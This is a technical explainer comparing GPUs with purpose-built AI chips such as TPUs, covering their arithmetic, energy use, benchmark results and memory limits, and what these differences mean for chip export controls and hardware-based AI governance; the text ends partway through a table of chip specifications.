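# GPUs versus purpose-built AI chips, and what the difference means for hardware-based controls

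## The kinds of AI chip and why the difference matters for policy

An AI chip is a computer chip designed or adapted to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly and cheaply. Most of the world's AI computing power comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), descendants of the chips that drew images for video games. Nvidia, the largest designer of GPUs, accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend were instead designed for neural networks from the start. Neural networks also run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the buyer can rewire.

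Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China, and researchers have proposed going further by building monitoring functions into the chips. How well these measures work depends partly on which chips can handle AI workloads, so the old engineering debate about GPUs and purpose-built chips now matters for policy too.

### What the chips compute

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights. To use it, a computer turns the input (words, say) into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, one layer of the network after another. Here is a tiny layer with two words as input, one word to a row, each word represented by two numbers:

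```
  inputs       weights       outputs
 | 1  2 |     | 5  6 |     | 19  22 |
 | 3  4 |  ×  | 7  8 |  =  | 43  50 |
```

In matrix multiplication, each output combines a row of inputs with a column of weights. The top left output in the example is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. Calculating all four outputs takes eight multiplications and four additions, or twelve floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes about two billion. Between layers, the network applies a simple function, such as replacing every negative number with zero, but that takes little computation by comparison. None of the four outputs depends on the others, so four circuits could calculate them at the same time. A chip with thousands of modest circuits is therefore better suited to this work than a chip with a few excellent ones.

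FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures its speed. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any system that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives this threshold as an example of regulation by computing power. Nvidia's B200 GPU is rated at 9,000 trillion operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. At that speed, one B200 would take about 350 years to reach the threshold.

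That rated speed applies only to 4-bit numbers. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store a number, and shorter numbers take up less memory and need fewer transistors to process. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision doubles a chip's speed. Over the past decade, developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and they have little or no room to go lower. A quoted speed means very little without its precision, so the US export rules multiply speed by precision.

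Besides doing arithmetic, the chip must fetch the weights from memory. The rate at which it can do this is its memory bandwidth, and how much this matters depends on the task. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error, works out how much each weight contributed to it and adjusts all the weights slightly. Inference means running the trained network without changing its weights. In a language model, inference has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, as in the two-row example above. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and because each token depends on the one before, the chip has only one row to work on at a time.

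A single row in the example takes six operations instead of twelve, but the chip still has to fetch all four weights. With a thousand-token prompt, prefill does about a thousand times as much arithmetic per weight fetched as decode does. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model, takes up 140 gigabytes, according to *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing*, by the Substack writer sgopaluni. A B200 can read 8,000 gigabytes per second, and it must read the entire model to write one token. That takes about 17.5 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 57 tokens per second, however fast the chip multiplies. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users together, so the chip can use each weight it fetches for all of their rows. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes this batching as the way to get the most out of a GPU.

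### What the factory fixes and what the user can change

The four kinds of chip that run neural networks differ in how much remains open after manufacture.

| Chip | What the factory fixes | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| CPU (central processing unit), the main processor of an ordinary computer | A small number of powerful cores, suited to a few tasks at a time | The program, which can be of almost any kind |
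| GPU | Many smaller cores that work in parallel; in data-centre models, also units for matrix arithmetic | The program, though only work that splits into many similar pieces runs fast |
| FPGA | Standard logic blocks and the wiring that can join them | The connections between the blocks, and so the circuit itself |
| AI ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), such as the TPU | Circuits laid out for neural-network arithmetic | The network and its weights, within the operations that the circuits support |

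A TPU is an AI ASIC, but it can run any neural network made up of operations it supports. A designer could make a much more specialized chip by etching one trained model into the silicon. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, worried that if someone later found a bias or a security flaw in such a model, the owner would have to replace the processor instead of updating the software.

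The term "general-purpose" is just as relative. A data-centre GPU is general-purpose compared with a TPU but specialised compared with a CPU. Nvidia's GPUs gained tensor cores, which do only matrix arithmetic, and Intel later put comparable blocks into an FPGA. *Beyond Peak Performance* (Boutros, Nurvitadhi and colleagues, 2023) compares two chips with such units, Nvidia's T4 (with a peak of 130 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers) and Intel's Stratix 10 NX. Both chips are now old, but they show designers making two supposedly flexible devices more specialised in the same way. Epoch AI's overview lists Nvidia's current GPUs among specialised AI chips and treats "GPU" as a name they inherited.

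This makes rules awkward to draft. Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that "AI chips" has no fully agreed definition, as CSET reported. A restriction on "GPUs" would miss the TPU, and one on "chips designed only for AI" might miss Nvidia's chips, so measured performance is a more workable test.

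### Where the question came from

Google began using TPUs for inference in 2015 but said little about them until 2017. That year, BigDATAwire's *New AI Chips to Give GPUs a Run for Deep Learning Money* (2017) reported that a generation of purpose-built chips seemed about to arrive. A year later, Hwang considered whether such chips would displace the GPU. He wrote that specialised hardware does one job faster and with less energy, but costs more to develop, pays off only in large quantities and adapts badly when the job changes.

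Hwang thought the evidence was too poor to say how purpose-built chips compared with GPUs. Google claimed that its TPU ran inference fifteen to thirty times faster than the GPUs and CPUs of the day, and Nvidia replied that Google had left Nvidia's newest hardware out of the comparison. Graphcore, a start-up, claimed that eight of its cards matched 128 GPUs. The industry had no common test that could settle such claims. GPUs seemed to have a more secure advantage in training, because ASICs and FPGAs had tended to calculate less precisely and to have too little memory bandwidth. But Hwang saw that gap closing too, since Google's latest TPU could both train and run models.

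His paper links its market forecast to governance. He expected specialised chips to separate training and inference geographically. Training would stay in a small number of large data centres, while inference would spread to cameras, cars and phones. That would protect privacy in some cases, since a phone could sort its owner's photographs without uploading them. It would also make surveillance cheaper and let people misuse a model without any cloud provider seeing it.

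The forecast was partly right. Smartphones run small models on built-in AI circuits, as IEEE's *AI Accelerators* describes. But Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, which is too large for the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100, let alone a phone, so inference with models of that size or larger still mostly happens where an operator or a regulator could find it. The market has changed far more since 2018, when no major company was mass-producing ASICs for machine learning and selling them to the public. Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s.

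Hwang concluded that hardware is easier for governments to control than software or data, because its production is more centralised and easier to monitor. He doubted that this would last, because new methods might let models learn from fewer examples and so need less computation. Worry about access to chips might itself push researchers to find such methods.

Two years later, *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020), a CSET report, gave the argument the form that has shaped policy since. It grouped GPUs, FPGAs and AI-specific ASICs together and compared them with CPUs. Khan and Mann reasoned that governments cannot effectively control general-purpose AI software, datasets or algorithms, which leaves the hardware. Training a leading system could take a month and cost $100 million even on AI chips. Using general-purpose or older chips would cost tens to thousands of times more, and a thousandfold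 increase would bring the cost to $100 billion. The supply chain for the best chips ran through the United States and a few allied democracies. Khan and Mann saw this as an opening for export controls, though they left the choice of targets to other reports.

The advantage combines two separate gains. Khan (2020), in *Why AI Chips Matter*, the short policy brief that accompanied the report, put the gain from newer manufacturing at a factor of at least 10 over the life of a chip, and the gain from AI-specific design at 10 to 1,000 for training. Multiplied together, these give 100 to 10,000. On those figures, a country that designs its own AI chips but has to make them in an outdated factory keeps the whole gain from design and loses a factor of 10 or more from manufacturing, which is a serious handicap but far smaller than the combined figure suggests.

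Khan and Mann's ratio also doesn't show whether it matters to a government if a rival obtains GPUs or TPUs, because it is a comparison with CPUs, and both chips beat a CPU by a wide margin. *Compute Governance*, a sceptical post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, accepted that specialised hardware is more efficient. But it said it was unclear whether such hardware is necessary for cutting-edge research or merely convenient, given how quickly better algorithms were reducing the computation required.

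### What counts as a hardware-based control

A hardware-based control is any rule or device that governs AI by governing the chips it needs. The wider literature calls this "compute governance", which *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a broad range of policies that share only a focus on hardware rather than software. Controlling chips is attractive because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy a model without limit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why computing power suits regulation: outsiders can detect it, governments can deny people access to it, regulators can count it, and few companies produce it.

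An export licence is the simplest control of this kind. It lets officials decide who may buy a chip without changing the chip itself. But it works only if officials can also tell where a chip goes after the sale, catch shipments that pass through third countries, and stop a barred buyer from renting the same computing power in the cloud or assembling it from many weaker chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls alone provide none of these abilities, and hardware mechanisms are the way to close the gap.

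Location verification is the best-known proposal. It would let a chip's owner show, at low cost, that the chip is still where its licence requires it to be. In May 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended location verification to combat smuggling (CNAS, 2026). It also recommended tighter controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor in a modern AI chip.

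### Three questions in one

People who ask whether GPUs or purpose-built chips are "better" may want to know any of three things, and the answers need not agree.

Buyers want to know which design computes more per dollar and per watt. The companies Hwang describes argued about this in 2017, and it is still hard to settle with a single number because memory bandwidth can matter more than FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so measuring FLOP/s alone would have missed much of the growth in inference capacity.

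For judging a country's prospects in AI, a record of which chip designs have been used to produce capable models is more useful than the chips' specifications. A chip with excellent specifications is of little help if engineers cannot get their software to run on it or if nobody can manufacture it in sufficient numbers.

The engineering differences between GPUs and purpose-built chips may affect how easily regulators can control them less than one would expect. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and three companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory. Restrictions on either would affect both GPUs and Google's TPUs. Once the chips are made, however, Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, while Google has mainly put TPUs into its own data centres. A regulator trying to locate the chips would therefore have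 to ask many owners about Nvidia's, but only Google about most TPUs.

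## How GPUs and purpose-built chips do arithmetic

A GPU and a TPU would both do eight multiplications to calculate 19, 22, 43 and 50 in the previous section's example. The chips differ in how they move numbers to the multiplying circuits and in how much other work they do along the way. That other work uses energy, and avoiding it is the main engineering argument for a purpose-built chip.

### The multiplication on a GPU

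An Nvidia GPU is a collection of streaming multiprocessors, small processors that each have their own schedulers, storage and arithmetic circuits (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). A GPU program splits its work into threads. Each thread follows the same instructions on its own piece of the data and keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, which are tiny, very fast stores next to the arithmetic circuits. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, and a scheduler selects which group runs next at each clock cycle.

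Suppose the programmer assigns one thread to each of the four outputs. Once the inputs and weights are in the registers, two instructions finish the job:

| Instruction | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Thread 3 | Thread 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 0 + 1×5 = 5 | 0 + 1×6 = 6 | 0 + 3×5 = 15 | 0 + 3×6 = 18 |
| Multiply and add | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 18 + 4×8 = 50 |

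For each row of that table, the scheduler picks a group of threads whose data are ready. The processor then fetches the instruction, decodes it, reads three numbers per thread from the registers, does the arithmetic and writes one number back. That makes 24 reads and 8 writes, although the input was only 8 different numbers.

A GPU's thread-management hardware is useful when the work is irregular. The scheduler switches to another group of threads when one is waiting for data, and threads can take different branches of a program. Matrix multiplication needs very little of this, because the programmer knows every step in advance.

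Nvidia introduced the tensor core in its 2017 Volta generation. It is a circuit inside the streaming multiprocessor that multiplies two small matrices and adds a third in response to a single instruction. The first tensor cores worked on 4 by 4 matrices and each did 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The 2 by 2 example would fit in one corner of these matrices, with zeros filling the rest. Later tensor cores take larger matrices. Programmers can still use the ordinary cores, but tensor cores do arithmetic about a hundred times as fast, according to Modal's *GPU Glossary*.

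Threads still prepare the data, start the tensor cores and do everything that isn't matrix multiplication. But Nvidia has been moving some of their work to dedicated hardware. Its Hopper generation of 2022 added a unit that copies blocks of data between the GPU's main memory and the streaming multiprocessors while the threads do something else.

### The multiplication on a TPU

The TPU's main arithmetic circuit is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours every clock cycle. The weights enter the grid beforehand and stay there. In the example, the top two cells hold 5 and 6 and the bottom two hold 7 and 8. Inputs enter from the left and move right, while running sums move down. The top row receives 1 and then 3. The bottom row starts one cycle later and receives 2 and then 4, so that each input arrives together with the sum it belongs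 to.

| Cycle | Cell holding 5 | Cell holding 6 | Cell holding 7 | Cell holding 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The array reads each input and each weight once and writes out only the four finished results (in bold), so it needs 8 reads and 4 writes instead of 24 reads and 8 writes. Each weight stays in place while two rows of input pass through, and each input is used in two columns because one cell passes it to the next. The running sums never go back to a register. In an array of 256 by 256 cells, the size Google used in its first TPU, an input is read once and used in 256 multiplications.

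Purpose-built chips also avoid much of the control work that a GPU does. They don't need a scheduler to choose between groups of threads, and their cells don't have to fetch or decode an instruction for each multiplication. One instruction starts a large block of work, and the compiler (the software that translates a developer's code for the chip) plans the movement of data in advance.

A modern TPU still has some programmable parts. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), Google's presentation of its seventh-generation TPU, shows matrix units alongside vector units, which compute the simple functions between layers, and separate "SparseCores", which handle irregular lookups and communication between chips. Google uses the name "TensorCore" for a block that contains matrix units, a vector unit and their controls, so it is much larger than an Nvidia tensor core. Google seems satisfied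 with the basic design, since the paper summarised in Semiconductor Engineering's *Google Details Five Generations of TPU Training Supercomputers* (2026) has "architectural stability" in its title.

The array's weakness is that many of its cells sit idle when the input is small. Over four cycles it could do 16 multiplications, but it does only 8, because the numbers take time to spread through the grid and drain out again. With a thousand rows of input instead of two, the same grid would need 1,002 cycles and would be busy 99.8% of the time. Large arrays are therefore more efficient with large batches of work. Smaller units, like the tensor cores in a GPU, waste less capacity on small or awkwardly shaped matrices, but they have to read their data more often.

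### Where specialisation saves energy

In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, a 2023 talk at Stanford, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally gave figures for the energy all this machinery uses. On an ordinary processor, an ARM CPU, one instruction takes 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the 16-bit addition it might perform takes 0.032. More than 99.9% of the energy goes to things other than the addition.

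GPU instructions use less energy. Dally estimates that fetching one, decoding it and collecting the numbers it works on takes 30 picojoules, and he compares this with the energy used by the arithmetic that different instructions perform. His figures are for an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from them.

| What one instruction does | Energy for the arithmetic | Energy including overhead | Gain if the overhead vanished |
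|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ | 21 times |
| Four-element dot product | 6 pJ | 36 pJ | 6 times |
| Matrix multiplication on a tensor core, 16-bit | 110 pJ | 140 pJ | 1.3 times |
| Matrix multiplication on a tensor core, whole numbers | 160 pJ | 190 pJ | 1.2 times |

Dally lists the overhead as 2,000% for the single multiply-add and 22% for the 16-bit matrix instruction, but these percentages appear to have different bases. The 30-picojoule overhead is 2,000% of the 1.5 picojoules the multiply-add uses for arithmetic. For the matrix instruction, it is 27% of the 110 picojoules used for arithmetic, but about 21% of the 140-picojoule total. On either basis, the overhead matters less the more arithmetic an instruction does, because it hardly changes from one instruction to the next.

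The best evidence for the claim that tensor cores have removed most of the ASIC's advantage is a comparison of instruction overhead. A chip with no instruction overhead could be 21 times as efficient as a GPU that multiplies one pair of numbers per instruction, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as efficient as a GPU with tensor cores. A real TPU would gain less than that, since it has some instructions of its own.

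Dally works for the company with the most to gain from this conclusion, and his 30 picojoules are only part of the energy a GPU uses outside its arithmetic circuits. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. In the same talk, he says reading a single number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits, 50 from a large memory elsewhere on the chip and 640 from a separate memory chip. A design that reuses each number more often before fetching the next can therefore save energy even if instructions use none. A GPU also gives space to circuits that AI hardly uses, such as those for the 64-bit arithmetic of scientific simulations. Tensor cores speed up only matrix multiplication, so the rest of a network's computation still has the full overhead.

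So the claim is right about instructions, which were once by far the biggest inefficiency. It doesn't cover how much energy a purpose-built chip saves by moving less data and leaving out unneeded circuits. Measuring that requires comparing whole chips, and companies have been arguing about such comparisons since the first TPU.

### The 2017 comparison

Google described that first TPU in a 2017 paper by Jouppi and colleagues, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. The chip could run trained networks but not train them. Its systolic array had 65,536 cells, each of which did one 8-bit multiplication and one addition per cycle. At 700 million cycles per second, that comes to 92 trillion operations per second.

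Google compared it with an Intel server CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU, using neural networks from its own services. It was 15 to 30 times faster, the figure Hwang later cited, and its performance per watt was 30 to 80 times higher.

The K80 was a reasonable choice in that Google had it in its data centres and its manufacturing process was of the same generation as the TPU's. But its design dated from 2012, and it had no tensor cores and no fast way to do 8-bit arithmetic. It therefore ran the networks with 32-bit numbers, at a rated 2.8 trillion operations per second for each of its two processors. The TPU's rated speed was 33 times that. Some of Google's services also needed an answer within milliseconds, so the GPU could not process requests in the large batches it needed to run efficiently.

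Nvidia replied with figures for its newer P40, which did support 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia said the P40 ran twice as many inferences per second as the TPU, though it used 250 watts to the TPU's 75. If both companies' numbers are right, the TPU was slower than the P40 but still ran about 1.7 times as many inferences per second per watt. A large part of Google's result therefore came from using short numbers, which GPUs could use just as well once Nvidia built the circuits for them. Nvidia announced Volta, the first GPU generation with tensor cores, a month after Google's paper.

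### Rated speed and power today

People still make this mistake with current chips. The unofficial slides *Google TPUs Series* point out that many of Google's headline comparisons use Ironwood's 8-bit speed but the 16-bit speed of its predecessor, Trillium, which doubles the apparent gain. At equal precision, Ironwood is about 2.5 times as fast. The slides also list Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit ones, but halving the precision should only double the speed. The other factor of two comes from sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Most models don't meet that condition.

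The speeds in the table below are for 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity. Nvidia's and Amazon's figures are the companies' own specifications, and Ironwood's speed comes from Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy.

| Chip | Rated 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Power (watts) | Speed per watt | Manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 700 | 2.8 | TSMC 4N |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4,500 | 1,000 | 4.5 | TSMC 4NP |
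| Nvidia GB300, per GPU (2025) | 5,000 | 1,400 | 3.6 | TSMC 4NP |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 4,614 | about 600, unofficial | about 7.7 | undisclosed |
| Amazon Trainium3 (2025) | 2,517 | undisclosed | unknown | 3-nanometre |

Ironwood's large lead per watt depends on a power figure in *Google TPUs Series* whose origin is unclear and which Google has not confirmed. When Google announced Ironwood in 2025, it said that a full system of 9,216 chips used nearly 10 megawatts. That gives a rougher estimate of about 1,085 watts per chip, or 4.3 trillion operations per second per watt. This estimate appears to include the power used by other equipment, such as host computers and networking, while the B200's 4.5 covers only the GPU. So Ironwood is probably more efficient than the B200, but probably by much less than a factor of ten.

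Even a reliable figure wouldn't show how much of the advantage comes from the systolic array. Some of it could come from manufacturing, since a newer process lowers the energy of every operation whatever the design, or from clock speed, since a chip that runs more slowly at a lower voltage does more work per joule. A single column can also mislead. The GB300 falls to 3.6 at 8 bits, which looks like a step backwards from the B200, because Nvidia spent the chip's extra power and circuitry mainly on 4-bit arithmetic and memory.

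Del Sozzo and colleagues found a steadier trend over a longer period. From the mid-2000s to 2025, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while their power consumption took about 15 years to double, so most of the progress came from doing more computation per watt. They also criticise "Huang's law", a popular measure of Nvidia's progress named after its chief executive, because it counts each move to shorter numbers as a gain in speed. Its estimate of progress is nearly twice theirs.

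### Why chips fall short of their rating

A chip's rated speed is its speed when every multiplying circuit is busy in every cycle. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful arithmetic. In the four-cycle example above, it was 50%. In a 2017 paper, Google reported that the same chip performed about 86 of a possible 92 trillion operations per second on one image-processing network, a utilisation of 93%, but only 2.8 trillion, or 3%, on one of its language networks. Utilisation was lower on the language network because it needed far more data from memory for each multiplication.

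Current GPUs do much better than 3% in training but still leave most of their rated speed unused. NVIDIA reported in mid-2026 that a GB300 training the language model DeepSeek-V3 had gone from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second in three months, thanks to new software on unchanged hardware. Against the 8-bit rating of 5,000, that is a rise from 26% to 33%. (Some of the work used 16-bit numbers, for which the rating is lower, so the true utilisation was somewhat higher.)

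The changes behind that gain show what keeps GPUs from running at full speed. Nvidia's engineers stopped the GPUs from waiting for instructions from the CPU. They merged separate steps so that intermediate results could stay in the registers instead of going out to memory and back. They also divided the model's layers more evenly between groups of GPUs, which alone saved 4%, because a group that finishes early has to wait for the others. TPUs have similar problems. *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, a tuning guide on Google's developer forum, warns that even Ironwood's fast main memory can limit the speed of its vector units.

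Power limits also affect a chip's speed. The British benchmarking company Krai tested two versions of Nvidia's Hopper GPU on the same task, and its results appear in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). One version drew about 510 watts during training and the other about 700. The lower-power version took 30–35% longer, which Krai attributed largely to the difference in power.

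For these reasons, a new chip rarely delivers its full rated improvement at once. When Google first submitted Trillium to a public training test in 2024, it was only 8% faster than the older TPU v5p in a system of 2,048 chips (XPU.pub, 2024). Google had advertised a 4.7-fold improvement over the v5e, which is about half as powerful as the v5p, so Trillium should have been more than twice as fast as the v5p. In the same round, Nvidia's Blackwell was 1.7 times as fast as the H100 on a task where XPU.pub had expected 3 times.

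### What the latest training tests show

The test was MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. It is the closest thing the industry has to the common benchmark that Hwang found missing in 2018. Companies train a specified model to a set quality, and their score is the time this takes. In the "closed" division, they must all use the same model. Each company runs the test several times, discards the fastest and slowest results, and averages the rest. The remaining uncertainty is very roughly 5%, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*. Because the model has to reach the set quality, a company can't win with fast arithmetic that is too imprecise to train it to that level.

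In June 2026, MLCommons added DeepSeek-V3 to the test. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. MLCommons (2026) says all the major new generative models of the past two years use some form of this design. Google entered only GPU systems in June, but entered TPUs again in November. Google (2026) published ten results from the November round, covering both Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the November times for DeepSeek-V3 together. The table below adds the June results of the cloud company CoreWeave, which used three of the same system sizes. Chip-minutes are the number of chips multiplied by the time in minutes, so a lower figure means each chip did more work per minute.

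| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes | Round (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,300 | November |
| Google Ironwood | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,700 | November |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,900 | November |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,300 | June |
| Nvidia GB300 | 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,700 | June |
| Nvidia GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,500 | June |
| Nvidia GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 8,200 | November |
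| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,200 | November |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,100 | November |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 | November |

At equal sizes, Ironwood took 9–16% less time than the GB300, but the GPU results are five months older, and software had improved in the meantime. Adding chips normally makes each one less productive because they spend more time communicating, yet the 10,240 GB300s in November needed fewer chip-minutes than the 8,192 in June. A November run at Ironwood's sizes might well have matched Ironwood's times. Ironwood and the GB300 are therefore probably about equal per chip, which fits their similar 8-bit ratings. Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, is roughly twice as fast as either, though the only Rubin result here comes from a fairly small system, which gives it an advantage in the comparison with Ironwood.

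These times don't account for energy use, so they can't confirm Ironwood's likely advantage per watt. The timed runs also cover only a small fraction of the training that a finished model needs, which is why they take minutes instead of weeks.

Companies also choose which tests to enter. Only four of Google's ten November results used TPUs: the three above and one for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. In that test, 640 Ironwood chips took 18 minutes to bring a 397-billion-parameter model to the required standard in programming. According to a post on Nvidia's own blog, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), only Nvidia's platform had results on every test. Amazon was not among the 24 organisations that took part in June, so buyers have to rely on Amazon's word or run their own tests to find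 out how much of Trainium's rated speed they would get in practice.

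## How memory and chip-to-chip links change the comparison

Fast arithmetic improves a chip's score on MLPerf Training. Decode, the stage in which a model generates its answer token by token, depends far more on memory, so two chips with the same rated arithmetic speed can generate text at very different speeds.

### The roofline model

The roofline model is a simple way to work out whether arithmetic or memory will hold a chip back:

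```
attainable speed = the smaller of
                   (a) peak speed
                   (b) memory bandwidth × operations per byte
```

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a task involves for each byte the chip reads from memory. The formula's graph of speed against operations per byte slopes upward and then goes flat, which is why it is called the roofline model.

An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, a ratio of 591 operations per byte. Any task with less arithmetic per byte leaves some of the multiplying circuits idle. Prefill with a thousand-token prompt does about 2,000 operations per byte. Decode for a few users does only one or two, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing. Wing puts the ratio for a typical GPU at 200 to 300, which fits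 the H100's 16-bit speed. It also estimates that peak computing speed has grown about 60,000-fold in two decades and memory bandwidth only 100-fold, so the ratio keeps rising further above what decode can use.

### One user and many users

With 8-bit weights, rather than the 16-bit weights used in the first section, Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 70 gigabytes and just fits in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The chip has to read all 70 gigabytes for each token, and it reads at most 3,350 gigabytes per second, so one user gets at most 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second. Nvidia's H200 has faster memory, which SemiAnalysis lists at 4,800 gigabytes per second, so its limit is 69 tokens per second, even though it has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100 and would rank level with it by FLOP/s.

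Generating a token for a single user uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations per byte of weights. By the formula, the H100 runs at 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak. Batching raises that share, as the table shows for one H100.

| Users served together | Operations per byte | Attainable speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
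|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.7 | 48 | 48 |
| 32 | 64 | 214 | 48 | 1,530 |
| 295 | 590 | 1,977 | 48 | 14,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,979 | 14 | 14,100 |

Up to about 295 users, each newcomer is free. After that, the chip has no arithmetic to spare and everyone's answers slow down.

A real H100 would never get that far with this model, because each conversation also needs its own memory. A language model stores intermediate results for each token it has processed, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The chip has to read this store, called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), along with the weights. Suppose each user's cache takes up 1 gigabyte. After loading the weights, the H100 has room for 10 users, who together get about 420 tokens per second. The H200, with 141 gigabytes of memory, has room for 71 users, who together get about 2,400 tokens per second. Its bandwidth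 is only 1.4 times the H100's, but its total output is nearly six times as high, mostly because it can hold more conversations.

This also affects who can run large models cheaply. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a forum post, gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model spread over 20 H100s. For a single user, reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so the chips use 0.2% of their capacity. An operator with few customers pays for nearly all of that idle time, while one with many can spread the cost among them.

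### Splitting one model across several chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is too big even for a server of B200s, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

Engineers can divide a model across chips in two main ways. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers. This makes room for the model but doesn't produce a single user's tokens any faster, because the chips work on each token one after another. In tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of every layer. The chips read their slices at the same time, which speeds up each token, but they have to combine their results before moving to the next layer.

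Eight H100s that each hold a slice of the 70-gigabyte model can read it in 2.6 milliseconds, which limits them to about 380 tokens per second. If the model has 80 layers and the chips exchange results twice per layer, at 10 microseconds per exchange, the exchanges add 1.6 milliseconds and the limit falls to about 240. As engineers add more chips, the reading time shrinks while the exchanges take at least as long as before, so a fast connection becomes more valuable.

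Nvidia has responded by connecting more GPUs with its fastest links, joining 72 of them in one rack in its GB200 and GB300 systems. SemiAnalysis lists the GB200's link speed at 900 gigabytes per second per chip. That is about a ninth of the speed at which a B200 reads its own memory, so engineers try to move as little data as possible between chips.

### Chips that keep the weights on board

GPUs and TPUs keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, while chips from the American companies Groq and Cerebras keep them in SRAM, which is memory on the processor chip itself. A chip can read SRAM far faster than HBM, but SRAM takes up so much silicon that an ordinary chip has room for very little of it.

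Groq accepts the small memory on each chip and uses many chips. Its processor has no external memory for weights. It also has no hardware for scheduling operations as a program runs, because the compiler schedules every step in advance. Cerebras instead makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips.

Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, collected the specifications in the next table. The last column is calculated from them.

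| Chip | Memory for weights | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Edge of the roof (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | HBM | 80 | 3.35 | 1,979 | 591 |
| AMD MI300X | HBM | 192 | 5.3 | 2,614 | 493 |
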